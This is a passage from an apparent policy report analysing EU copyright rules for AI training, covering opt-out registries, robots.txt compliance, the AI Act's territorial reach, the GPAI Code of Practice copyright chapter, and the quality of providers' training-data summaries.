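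Both sides have objections to a register. *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, from the academic publishers' association STM, says that a register would be expensive and would not resolve doubts about whether AI companies respect opt-outs. Bitkom says that if registration is voluntary, a developer can't conclude that an unregistered work is free to use, so it would have to check both the register and robots.txt. It also warns that people could register works they don't own.

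Making registration compulsory would meet Bitkom's first objection, but the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, does not allow authors' rights to depend on formalities such as registration. The Commission says it wants to avoid circumventing its obligations under the treaty. So a register would most likely remain an additional option that helps rightsholders who sign up but gives developers only a limited guarantee. I think a register is still worth piloting, mainly because no other tool deals with copies found outside the rightsholder's website.

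### How many sites opt out, and do crawlers comply?

There is little good evidence on these questions, despite the strength of the complaints. Bitkom cites the 2024 edition of the Web Almanac, a survey of web technology, which found robots.txt in use on almost 84% of the sites it measured. That figure doesn't measure how many sites refuse AI training, because it includes robots.txt files that contain only instructions for search engines. The share of sites that turn away AI crawlers is presumably much lower.

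Parliament refers to evidence that AI companies ignore opt-outs, and Creative Commons says there is "no respect" for existing tools such as robots.txt, but neither gives a figure for how often this happens. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made roughly 1 billion requests in a recent 30-day period. This total shows how active the crawlers are, but measuring compliance would require comparing each request with the robots.txt rules in force on that site at that moment.

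Even a careful comparison would miss some violations. A crawler that hides its identity looks like an ordinary visitor in a website's records, and those records don't show what happens after the visit. A company might fetch a page for its search engine and later train on it, or obey robots.txt itself but buy the same pages from someone who ignored it. Crawler data can expose a company that openly ignores opt-outs, but it can't confirm that a company has kept a particular work out of its training data.

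### Does the duty apply to training outside the EU?

Recital 106, in the AI Act's preamble, says that providers should meet the copyright-policy duty wherever the training took place. The duty would have much less effect if it applied only to training in Europe, since American developers produced 40 frontier AI models in 2024 and European developers three, by Bitkom's count. According to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), the aim is to keep developers from gaining an advantage by training in countries with laxer rules. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar, told MLex that the recital creates more confusion than clarity.

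The confusion arises because copyright is territorial. Whether a copy is lawful depends on the law of the country where it is made. If a company copies a German photographer's pictures onto servers in California, American law normally applies, and it doesn't include Article 4 or the opt-out in Article 4(3).

On a narrow reading, Article 53(1)(c) doesn't require a company that copies only in California to follow EU opt-outs. The article requires a policy to comply with *Union* copyright law, and such a company has no Union copyright law to comply with. A recital can help to interpret an article, but it can't create a duty that the article doesn't contain. Bitkom similarly argues that applying EU copyright rules to training abroad would conflict with international norms, might provoke retaliation, and would force developers to follow several inconsistent laws for the same act of training.

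On the broad reading, the duty is a condition for selling in the EU. The Act applies when a company places a model on the European market, and the EU often sets conditions for products made elsewhere. The company may copy as American law allows, but it needs a policy that respects European opt-outs if it wants European customers. This reading fits the recital's purpose much better, and it gives the words "identify and comply with" some effect for the companies that build most of the leading models. Bitkom's worry about inconsistent laws also looks overstated. Even if American law permits a company to train on a work without asking, the company can comply with both systems by skipping the work, because American law doesn't require it to train on it.

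I lean towards the broad reading for the AI Act itself, though it rests heavily on a recital. Under that reading, the Commission could act against a provider with an inadequate policy, but the photographer would gain no copyright claim in a European court for copying that took place in California.

Parliament wants to go further. In its resolution it called for EU copyright law itself to apply to any generative model on the European market, wherever it was trained, and for models that don't comply to be barred. In one paragraph it presented this as the right way to interpret the principle of territoriality, but elsewhere it said the principle "must be adapted", which is closer to admitting that the law would have to change. The Commission's written reply addressed many parts of the resolution, but not that paragraph.

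The Court of Justice may not resolve the question soon either. Szpunar discusses training outside the EU in the part of his opinion on hypothetical matters, where he reserves the right to refine some of his views in future cases. If the judges follow his advice and leave those matters aside, companies that train abroad will still not know whether a European opt-out binds them.

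## What does the Code of Practice add, and for whom?

Article 53(1)(c) requires a copyright policy but gives almost no detail about its contents. The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice gives providers that choose to sign that detail in five measures. Independent experts wrote the Code between late 2024 and July 2025, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. Two legal scholars, Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), wrote the final text on copyright in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

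The dispute about training outside the EU matters less for companies that have signed the Code. Their commitments cover every general-purpose model they place on the EU market, and the commitments on crawling have no geographical limit. A signatory that crawls from California has therefore promised to obey a German website's robots.txt file, whichever reading of recital 106 is right.

### What following the Code proves

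The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for showing compliance with the AI Act. A signatory can show the AI Office that it carries out the Code's measures instead of devising its own method of proof. But following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance even with the AI Act, so the AI Office could still find a signatory in breach.

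The Code has no such effect for copyright law. The chapter leaves it to the courts to interpret copyright law, and a company that follows every measure can still lose a copyright case. Before copying anything in a member state, signatories also have to check that their policy complies with that state's law implementing the Copyright Directive.

Differences between national laws complicate that check. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a study of opt-outs from AI training, compares how five countries wrote Article 4(3) into national law. Poland requires a machine-readable form with metadata, while Slovakia requires no particular form. A signatory that ignores a plain-language refusal on a Slovak website might therefore meet all its commitments under the Code and still infringe copyright in Slovakia.

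### The five measures

| Measure | Main commitments | What softens them | What the AI Act alone requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Policy | Write the policy in a single document, apply it, keep it up to date and assign responsibility for it | Publishing a summary is optional | A policy, in no set form |
| 1.2 Lawful access | When crawling, respect paywalls and other access controls, and skip known piracy sites | A site counts only if a European court or public authority has recognised it as a persistent, commercial-scale infringer | Nothing specific, though copyright law itself makes lawful access a condition of Article 4 |
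| 1.3 Opt-outs | When crawling, follow robots.txt and other accepted protocols; publish information about crawlers | Other protocols must be formal standards, or "widely adopted" and "generally agreed" | A policy to identify and comply with opt-outs |
| 1.4 Output | Build safeguards against infringing copies of training content, and prohibit infringing uses | Safeguards need only be "appropriate and proportionate" | Nothing specific |
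| 1.5 Complaints | Name a contact for rightsholders and act on their complaints | Complaints must be precise and substantiated; the time limit is "reasonable" | No contact or complaints procedure for rightsholders |

Measure 1.1 mainly helps the AI Office, which can ask for a signatory's copyright policy as a single document and find out who is responsible for it. If the signatory keeps the policy private, rightsholders such as publishers can't compare what the company promised with what its crawlers do.

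The piracy commitment in Measure 1.2 covers only sites that a court or authority has already recognised as pirate sites. The Swedish anti-piracy group Rättighetsalliansen objected to this condition in its paper *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, because court proceedings take a long time and companies could scrape any pirate site not yet recognised. The final text keeps the condition. It gives companies a clear list to work from, which is easier than judging every website themselves. But a pirated copy doesn't become lawfully accessible because its host is missing from the list, so a company that scraped it would still have no protection under Article 4.

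Measure 1.2 also covers only web crawling. A company that downloads pirated books in bulk through a file-sharing network isn't using a crawler, so it arguably breaks none of the measure's commitments, though it would still have a serious problem under copyright law.

Under Measure 1.3, robots.txt is the only opt-out tool that signatories must follow without further conditions. They must follow another protocol only if an international or European standards organisation has adopted it, or if it is technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and agreed in a process run at EU level. The Commission's planned list is meant to settle which protocols meet the second test. Until the list is published, a signatory can dispute whether a newer protocol qualifies.

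Many publishers also fear that refusing AI training will make their pages harder to find in search. The Code only encourages companies that run search engines to take appropriate measures so that opting out doesn't directly harm a site's indexing. Google and Microsoft have signed the Code, but neither has made a firm commitment to prevent such harm.

Measure 1.4 applies whether the provider builds its own chatbot or supplies the model to another company. It covers only infringing copies, so it doesn't apply to lawful quotation or parody. A court ruling gives providers a separate reason to take output seriously. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided in November 2025, a Munich court treated song lyrics that a model had memorised and reproduced as infringing copies.

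Complaints under Measure 1.5 must concern a breach of the Code's commitments. The photographer who opted out in 2026 has a good complaint if their website's records show a signatory's crawler fetching photos that robots.txt disallowed. They will struggle to make a complaint "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated" if they only suspect that an AI model was trained on their pictures. The signatory may dismiss a complaint that is manifestly unfounded, and the Code provides no appeal against its decision.

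### What changed between the drafts

The experts published three drafts before the final version, which came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*, attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of getting both AI developers and the creative industries comfortable with the copyright provisions. It finds that many of the last changes favoured rightsholders. A comparison with the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) bears this out, with one large exception:

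| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Piracy sites | "Reasonable efforts" to exclude them | A firm commitment to exclude them |
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | "Best efforts" to comply | A firm commitment, for protocols that qualify |
| Information about crawlers | Reasonable measures, with publication as an example | Publication, plus automatic notice of updates |
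| Open-source models | No commitment on infringing uses | A warning to users in the documentation |
| Complaints | No express commitment to act on them | Diligent handling within a reasonable time |
| Allowance for small firms | Covers every commitment | Covers only commitments that require "proportionate" measures |
| Data crawled by others | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether the crawlers followed robots.txt | No commitment |

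The allowance for small firms had shrunk a good deal by the final text, where "proportionate" appears only in the measure on output. On a literal reading, a start-up that signs the Code must handle piracy sites, opt-outs and complaints just as Google does.

The experts struggled most with model output. The first draft encouraged providers to supply a model only to companies that promised to avoid repeatedly generating near-copies of protected works. According to COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft* (2024), several AI providers and civil society groups objected that this went beyond Article 53(1)(c), which applies to models, not the products built on them. The second draft instead addressed overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it can reproduce parts of it, and the third addressed memorisation.

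COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the chair then had doubts about the word "memorisation", which has no legal definition. The final text lets the provider choose the technique. That makes sense for a fast-moving technology, but it also allows output filters, which COMMUNIA had opposed because they can block lawful uses such as parody.

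The exception in the providers' favour concerns data that others collected. Under the first draft, providers were to make reasonable checks before signing a contract for a data set. Under the third, they were to find out, for instance from the supplier's website, whether the crawlers had followed robots.txt, but they didn't have to check individual works. The final version dropped even this, after criticism from "all categories of stakeholders", according to COMMUNIA.

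Many developers train on data sets that others collected. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers did no crawling and used established data sets from research institutions and other organisations. They acknowledge that they rely on those suppliers to have respected opt-outs. A signatory that worked the same way would have no commitment to check whether suppliers had done so, because Measure 1.3 applies only to crawling by the signatory or on its behalf.

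The lack of commitments on second-hand data is probably the copyright chapter's biggest gap. Article 53(1)(c) doesn't exempt such data, so the Code may require less than the AI Act does. Rightsholders can still sue, since the Code's final text leaves copyright law on such data unchanged. But the Commission has declared the Code adequate, and the AI Office would find it awkward to tell a signatory that following the Code isn't enough.

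### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and European developers such as Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The Commission doesn't explain on the page why the number fell, but an earlier version listed at least one small firm, Accexible, that is no longer there.

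Meta, the most prominent absentee, refused to sign any of the Code because it considered the rules a restriction on innovation. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions "an over-reach", according to Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the initial list of signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba were still not listed in September 2026.

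Providers that refuse to sign must still have a copyright policy. Meta and xAI must show the AI Office by "alternative adequate means" that they comply with Article 53(1)(c). For example, they can choose a different method for detecting opt-outs, but they must persuade the AI Office that it works. They avoid the commitments that the Code adds to the Act. A rightsholder can hold OpenAI to its promise under the Code to handle complaints, but Meta has made no such promise.

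The difference may be narrowing in practice. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If that is accurate, the Code is becoming the standard for all providers. Legally, though, a non-signatory has to comply with the Act, not with the Code's chapters.

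### Objections from both sides

Rightsholders objected most strongly during the drafting. In a joint letter published by the European Magazine Media Association, a coalition from the cultural industries told Commissioner Virkkunen that the second draft had moved further from the AI Act's objectives on transparency and copyright. The final text met some of their demands. Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* credits it with "notable gains for rightsholders" and finds that almost all the relevant measures became firm commitments, except publication of the copyright policy and protection against losing visibility in search.

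COMMUNIA, which campaigns for users' rights, was more critical of the transparency provisions. It called the final version a missed opportunity and wrote that all commitments to public disclosure had been removed. This is too harsh, because although signatories may keep their policies private, as COMMUNIA says, Measure 1.3 commits them to "making public" the crawlers they use and how they respect opt-outs. That information is probably more useful than the policies to a website owner deciding which crawlers to block.

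The technology industry association CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, objected to the Code's "disproportionate measures outside the Act's remit", according to Piracy Monitor's *EU's AI Code of Practice includes transparency, copyright and security requirements*. It singled out complaint handling and the provisions for search engines. The objection to complaint handling has some merit because the Act requires no such procedure, although companies can avoid it by not signing the Code. The objection about search engines is weaker, because the Code only encourages companies to follow that provision.

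The Commission responded to the companies mostly by making signing attractive. It offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than it offers providers who prove compliance in other ways. It also said that the AI Office would treat new signatories who had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Slaughter and May notes that some commentators saw this as an incentive to sign. By contrast, Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join.

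During the drafting, the chair told critics of the reliance on robots.txt that it was the only opt-out tool in large-scale use, and so the only one that companies could firmly promise to follow. The final text moved away from that position, which led to the Commission's consultation on other protocols.

### Do signatories keep their promises?

There is some evidence that companies have set up the required procedures, but very little about how well those procedures work. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* is an online form for complaints that the company has broken its obligations under the Code's copyright chapter. A separate OpenAI page, *EU AI Act*, points to the form and the company's training-data summaries. OpenAI promises there to acknowledge and review reports, but gives no deadline. The page doesn't mention a summary of OpenAI's copyright policy, which the Code leaves optional.

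A company can satisfy part of Measure 1.5 by providing a complaint form, even if the form helps nobody. The Code doesn't require signatories to publish the information needed to judge the procedure: how many complaints they receive, how long they take to handle them and how often they change something as a result.

Information about crawlers should be easier to check, because signatories have to make it public. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office went through this commitment with signatories on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of a taskforce for applying the Code consistently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* adds that providers must disclose the other measures they use to respect opt-outs. Neither account says which signatories had published this information. The AI Office may have raised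 the subject a year after the Code's publication because practice was uneven, but it could equally have been giving routine guidance.

In February 2026, the OECD's *Mistral AI Accused of Massive Copyright Infringement in Model Training* (2026) recorded claims that Mistral, a signatory to the Code, had trained a model on thousands of protected books, songs and articles without permission and had disregarded opt-outs. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, and it doesn't show that Mistral broke the Code. Even if the claims are true, whether Mistral broke the Code would depend largely on how and when it obtained the works. Measures 1.2 and 1.3 wouldn't cover copies from another organisation's data set.

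The next planned change to signatories' obligations is the Commission's list of opt-out protocols, which could add to what Measure 1.3 requires without a change to the Code's text. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a revision of the copyright chapter.

### Which of the states' requests the chapter touches

The chapter responds most fully to the request for transparency, because website owners can learn which crawlers a signatory uses and how it handles opt-outs. This information doesn't show them whether the company trained on a particular work. On enforcement, the chapter lets rightsholders complain to the company, but the company judges those complaints itself. The commitment to respect paywalls concerns lawful access, and the output safeguards resemble an option in the 2025 Danish questionnaire, a duty to build systems that avoid infringing output.

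The chapter doesn't deal with payment, and the Code doesn't require signatories to agree licences with rightsholders or affect any they have agreed. Signatories acknowledge that copyright is based on prior consent unless an exception applies.

The larger drawback for the states may be that the Code is voluntary. Meta and xAI could both decline the copyright chapter, and xAI could still sign the chapter it preferred. A law could make complaint handling and crawler disclosure compulsory for both companies.

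## What does the training-data summary reveal, and what does it leave out?

A provider may keep its copyright policy private, but Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act obliges it to publish the training-data summary, so an author or illustrator who wants to know what went into a model will start there. If the provider has filled in the Commission's template properly, the summary gives the kinds of data used, the names of the largest public datasets and the websites that supplied the most material, but it doesn't list individual works. Many of the largest providers, however, haven't named the websites.

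### What the template asks for

Under Recital 107 of the AI Act, the summary should help rightsholders and others "exercise and enforce their rights", but it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and must take account of trade secrets. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) turned this into a six-page form. It came out on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish a summary began to apply.

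| Part of the template | What the provider must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | The model and its date of release in the EU; types of content, languages and the date of the newest data; the amount of text, images, audio and video, each in one of three ranges | Exact amounts, and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the rest | The works inside them |
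| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for which types of content | Who the rightsholders are and what they licensed |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones that are publicly known, and a general description of the rest | The names of datasets that aren't publicly known |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers, their behaviour and the period of collection; the kinds of site; the top domain names | All other domains, and individual pages |
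| User data | Whether it trained on users' prompts or on data from its other services, and which services | How much data it took |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it | The generated data itself |
| Other sources | A description in words, for example of media the provider digitised itself | Titles |
| Data processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | Details of its internal methods |

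The form covers every stage of training, including later fine-tuning. It doesn't cover articles that a chatbot fetches live to answer a question, unless the model is also trained on them, so publishers who worry mainly about live answers learn little from it.

Trade secrecy explains why the required level of detail varies so much. The Commission asks least about licensed data because the rightsholders signed the contracts and know what they licensed. This is less true of writers whose work is in a publisher's licensed archive, since they may not have seen the contract. Model providers must describe public datasets more fully because anyone can already inspect them. The exact mix of sources stays confidential because companies compete partly on how they choose and weight data.

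The ranges for the amount of data are very wide. The top one for text covers everything from 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) up. On a personal blog, Maynard compared 11 summaries and found that xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were in the same range as an open model with only three billion parameters. Open Future, a civil society group that had drafted its own template, criticizes the AI Office in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* for choosing approximate ranges over precise figures. Researchers lose more from this than rightsholders do, because an author couldn't learn from an exact token count whose text was used.

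Books can be hard to trace too, because a company that buys and scans printed books reports this under "other sources", where a sentence or two of description is enough.

### Which websites a provider must name

The provider ranks the domains it has scraped itself (addresses such as example.com) by the amount of content it took from each, and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The 1,000 limit applies once a company has scraped more than 20,000 domains, which any large web crawl will do.

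Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear whether the 10% applied to each type of content or to all content together, and how to measure size. The answers could determine whether an illustrator's website appears on the list. If a provider measures all content together in bytes, a site full of pictures ranks far above a text-only blog, but sites with video rank higher still. The Commission asks only that the list be representative across types of content.

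A more serious gap is that the rule applies only to scraping by the provider or on its behalf. A provider that gets its web pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive, reports a public dataset and need not name any websites. Rightsholders can look up their own domain in Common Crawl, but they need to know which edition the provider used. The Commission asks for the dataset's name and a link, and for the general approach if the provider used only part of it, but doesn't expressly ask for the edition.

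The summary for a modified model has a similar gap, because it covers only the added data and refers readers to the original model's summary for the rest. If the original is an older model, its summary may not exist until August 2027.

### What two illustrators learn

Suppose a large provider scrapes two million domains and names 200,000 of them, as the 10% rule requires. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

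The first illustrator has a personal website with sixty pictures, too few to reach the top tenth, so the site is among the 1.8 million that the provider doesn't name. The illustrator can learn almost nothing from its absence from the list, because nine out of ten scraped domains are absent too. But the summary gives the crawler's name and the months in which it collected data. If the website's visitor records go back that far, the illustrator can search them for the crawler. A match would show that the crawler fetched the pictures, though not that the company kept them for training.

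Without such records, the illustrator can ask the provider whether it scraped and trained on content from a particular domain. The Commission recommends that providers answer such requests from rightsholders, but this is voluntary, and a provider that ignores one hasn't broken the rule on summaries.

The second illustrator posts work on a large art platform, which the provider does name. The list gives only the platform's domain, not accounts or pages, so the illustrator knows that the provider trained on something from the platform but not what. The illustrator can't calculate the odds either, because the summary doesn't include the number of pictures on the platform or the number used, and companies don't choose pictures at random. If the platform hosted 300 million pictures and the provider had chosen 30 million at random, each picture would have had a one in ten chance of being included,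 and an illustrator with 200 pictures there could be almost certain that the provider had used at least one.

If the provider were a small firm, it would name 1,000 of the two million domains, or one in 2,000. The platform might still appear on the list, but the personal website would not.

Neither illustrator can tell from the summary whether the company used a particular picture. The Commission intended this. It says in its notice that disclosing individual works would go beyond Article 53(1)(d), which requires only a "summary".

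### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows the template's structure and is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release in the EU. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and says that it follows robots.txt and isn't designed to get around paywalls. The company also reports taking steps to apply opt-outs to public web datasets, which goes beyond the Code of Practice. For text, images, audio and video, OpenAI selected the top size range.

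OpenAI gives much less detail about its sources. It lists none of the top domain names the template calls for and instead describes kinds of site, including academic and patent repositories, government resources, "document-hosting and sharing services" and "region-specific portals". The second illustrator couldn't tell from this whether OpenAI had scraped the art platform, and the first could learn little beyond the crawler's name.

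The Commission's template is hard to read as permission to name no domains, because it calls for a list of the top 10% of domain names, gives "example.com" as the format and suggests a downloadable file. OpenAI might defend its summary by pointing to the Commission's notice, which refers to a summary of the top domains "in a summarised narrative form". That could mean a description in prose.

The answer on public datasets also looks incomplete. OpenAI ticked the boxes for text, images, video and audio, but the only large dataset it names is Common Crawl, as a source of text. The template counts a dataset as large if it supplies more than 3% of the public data of any one type. If no image dataset passed that threshold, OpenAI must have used at least 34, because 33 datasets at 3% each make only 99%. The same holds for video and audio. That is possible, but it seems more likely that OpenAI left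 out some names.

Other answers are hard to interpret:

- **Licensed data.** The template offers "yes" and "no". OpenAI added a third box, "other", and wrote that it enters into broad partnerships that may include access to non-public archives.
- **Private datasets.** OpenAI says that it worked with third parties to access data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts". OpenAI described the private data behind GPT-5.5 in the same sentence, with only the model's name changed.
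- **Period of crawling.** OpenAI gives approximately March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in 2015, so these dates can't refer only to visits by its own crawler, and it doesn't explain them.
- **Piracy.** OpenAI uses a US government list of piracy sites as a signal for excluding domains. It doesn't mention the sites recognised by European courts and authorities, which it promised to exclude when it signed the Code.

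In its FAQ, the European Commission says the summary will help rightsholders assess how far a provider respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining. OpenAI's summary describes what the company says its crawler is designed to do, but rightsholders can't learn from it whether the crawler did that on their own websites.

### How other providers compare

Some providers have done much better. The most detailed comparison comes from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The first two work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and the third works at Mozilla, which funded the study. The researchers divided the template into 242 checks, gave more weight to the important ones, and marked each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. One researcher scored each summary and another verified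 the result. The transparency grade measures whether a summary is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade measures whether people can find and understand the information.

In January 2026 they found only five documents to assess. They searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. The AI Accountability Lab has since graded many more in its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which is also the source of the grades for GPT-6 Astra below.

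| Model and provider | Transparency | Usefulness | What stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ | Every field filled in, with "not applicable" where needed |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | B+ | A | Trained only on licensed data, according to the provider |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | B+ | B+ | Thorough on public datasets; one field on synthetic data missing |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ | Sends readers to outside papers for details of public datasets |
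| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | C+ | D+ | Names Common Crawl and GPTBot, but no scraped website |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | D | F | Whole sections missing |

Blankvoort and colleagues gave Apertus full marks on public datasets and recommended its summary as an example for other providers. But a summary for Apertus was probably easier to write than one for GPT-6 Astra. The reviewers marked the usefulness of Apertus's section on scraped websites "not applicable", which suggests that the Swiss developers did no crawling of their own and had no domains to list.

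Bria's summary is among the most useful by this measure, yet an illustrator would learn very little from it about whose pictures Bria used, because the template requires almost no information about licensed data. The researchers also count optional fields as if they were required, so a provider can lose marks without breaking any rule. They had no access to the training data, so they couldn't check whether what providers wrote was true.

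Microsoft's F also needs a caveat. The company didn't say whether it had used public data, only that it follows the laws on personal information. But the researchers weren't sure that Microsoft meant the document as its official summary, and because Phi-4 came out before August 2025, Microsoft has until August 2027 to publish one.

### Have summaries improved since enforcement began?

Many more training-data summaries have been published since late 2025. At that time, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had released new models without publishing anything close to the level of detail in the template. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The lab's tracker now has 80 summaries,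 of which the lab has graded 64. The tracker also lists 46 other models that seem to need a summary and don't have one, though the lab calls this analysis preliminary.

Quality has improved less. The average grades in August were around C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. In the current tracker, 27 of the 64 graded summaries have a D+ or worse for usefulness, including every graded summary from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Google's two summaries each have a C. Smaller and more open projects, such as Pleias, Apertus and OpenLLM France, have most of the best grades.

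Training-data summaries are often weakest on the information rightsholders need most. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives OpenAI's summary for that model 91% for the usefulness of its general information, but 24% for scraped data and 8% for public datasets. The lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's summary 36% for transparency about public datasets and 35% for private ones.

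The lab's most important finding in August was that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most had mentioned Common Crawl without specifying the edition, and some, including Mistral, had not named their crawler. Without the crawler's name, the first illustrator couldn't search for it in the website's visitor records or block it in robots.txt. The lab also objects to phrases like "may use", which leave unclear whether the provider did what it describes.

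Summaries can also be hard to find. The Commission wants them clearly visible on the provider's website and available wherever the provider distributes the model. The lab found OpenAI's summary through a general help page on the AI Act, and reached some others only by following several links. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the AI Office host all summaries on one portal, which would be cheap and wouldn't expose trade secrets.

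One research group assigned all these grades, and a different weighting would change them. But anyone can check the finding about domains by opening a summary and looking for the list. Providers aren't listing domains as the template already requires, and the AI Office could address this under its existing powers.

### Parliament's proposal for a list of works

Even with a complete list of the top domains, the second illustrator still couldn't tell which pictures the company used. In its March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament proposed two different ways to go much further.

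In the preamble, Parliament says that providers must supply "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training", wherever the training took place. It extends this duty to companies that deploy AI systems and to content fetched live. The EU Intellectual Property Office or a similar body could notify rightsholders when a company has used their work. Parliament also says that merely stating which third-party content a company used doesn't reveal a trade secret.

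Parliament is more cautious in the numbered paragraphs, which contain its requests to the Commission. It asks for "transparency and source documentation" to go to a trusted intermediary, and for a better template. Where AI systems crawl the web continuously to answer questions, it wants crawlers to identify themselves to website operators and companies to keep detailed records of their crawling. These paragraphs don't mention the itemised list, and they ask for "due account" to be taken of trade secrets. Campaigners can therefore quote Parliament in favour of a list of works, but the Commission could meet its formal request with something less detailed.

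The governments asking for more transparency have been vaguer still. Neither Weimer nor Romania's culture ministry is on record as wanting an itemised list.

How much law would have to change depends on how much detail the fifteen states want. The Commission can revise its template whenever it considers this necessary, for instance to make providers name the edition of Common Crawl they used or list more domains. It probably can't use the template to demand a list of works, since the Act requires only a summary. The EU would have to amend the AI Act or pass a new law to require such a list.

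### Objections to listing every work

Bitkom supports the existing summary and opposes an itemised list. In its July 2026 paper, it calls the duty proportionate and says that only "meaningful transparency" lets rightsholders assess whether a company used their content. It also says providers must list the main domains "to the extent feasible", but the template's instruction on domains contains no such condition.

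#### Works have no serial numbers

Authors get copyright without registering, so there is no complete index of protected works or their owners. Bitkom uses this point to argue against a presumption of use, but it applies equally to requiring a list of works. A provider with a billion scraped pictures can't tell which are still in copyright, and a single web page may contain an article, a photograph and a drawing by three different people.

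This strong objection to a list of works has less force against a list of files. A provider could record each item's web address and a digital fingerprint of its content, then let rightsholders search for their works. LAION's dataset of billions of images shows that lists of that size are possible. The fingerprints would also identify copies on other people's websites, though they work less well for text, which companies often cut up and clean before training.

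#### Some providers don't know what they have

Bitkom says that itemised disclosure isn't feasible for some third-party datasets, which small firms depend on most. For public datasets, providers can simply name the exact edition and describe any filtering, so that rightsholders can search the dataset itself. Disclosure is harder for private datasets, particularly old ones whose suppliers kept poor records. A law could require suppliers to pass on their source lists in future. For models on the EU market before August 2025, the Commission lets providers leave gaps in the summary if they lack the information and explain why. A new law would need a similar allowance.

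Careful documentation would cost companies money, especially those that have to reconstruct their records years later. But several small projects received good grades, which suggests that being small isn't the main obstacle, at least for projects that mostly use public data.

#### Trade secrets

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it is valuable because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A complete list of the files that a company selected from the web could well qualify, because a competitor could use it to copy the selection, so Parliament's statement that such information isn't a trade secret seems too broad. The statement is more convincing about a single entry, because if the second illustrator learns that a company trained on one of their drawings, no competitor gains much.

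That is the main argument for an intermediary. The provider would deposit its records in confidence, and rightsholders could ask only about their own works. Bitkom replies that providers would still have to disclose their source lists, filtering rules and supplier contracts to the intermediary, which would become an attractive target for hackers. The intermediary might not need all of that, since a fingerprint search would answer the illustrator's question without the contracts or the filtering rules. Bitkom accepts that the difficulties don't make such a mechanism impossible.

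#### Would anyone use it?

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) argues that data-disclosure policies for AI often fall short of their aims, partly because they take little account of research on what makes disclosure effective. Most illustrators couldn't use a file with a billion entries unless somebody built a search tool for it. With such a tool, collecting societies could search for thousands of members at once, and publishers could check whole catalogues. The results might help them in court or in licence negotiations, but only if the law gave them a claim.

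#### The current rules are new

Bitkom also wants to give the existing rules time to work before the EU adds to them. That is reasonable for the missing domain names, since the Commission has been able to enforce the template only since August 2026 and summaries may improve. But it is a poor argument against requiring a list of works, because even a summary that fully follows the template wouldn't contain one.

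## Who enforces the duties, and can a rightsholder prove that a work was used?

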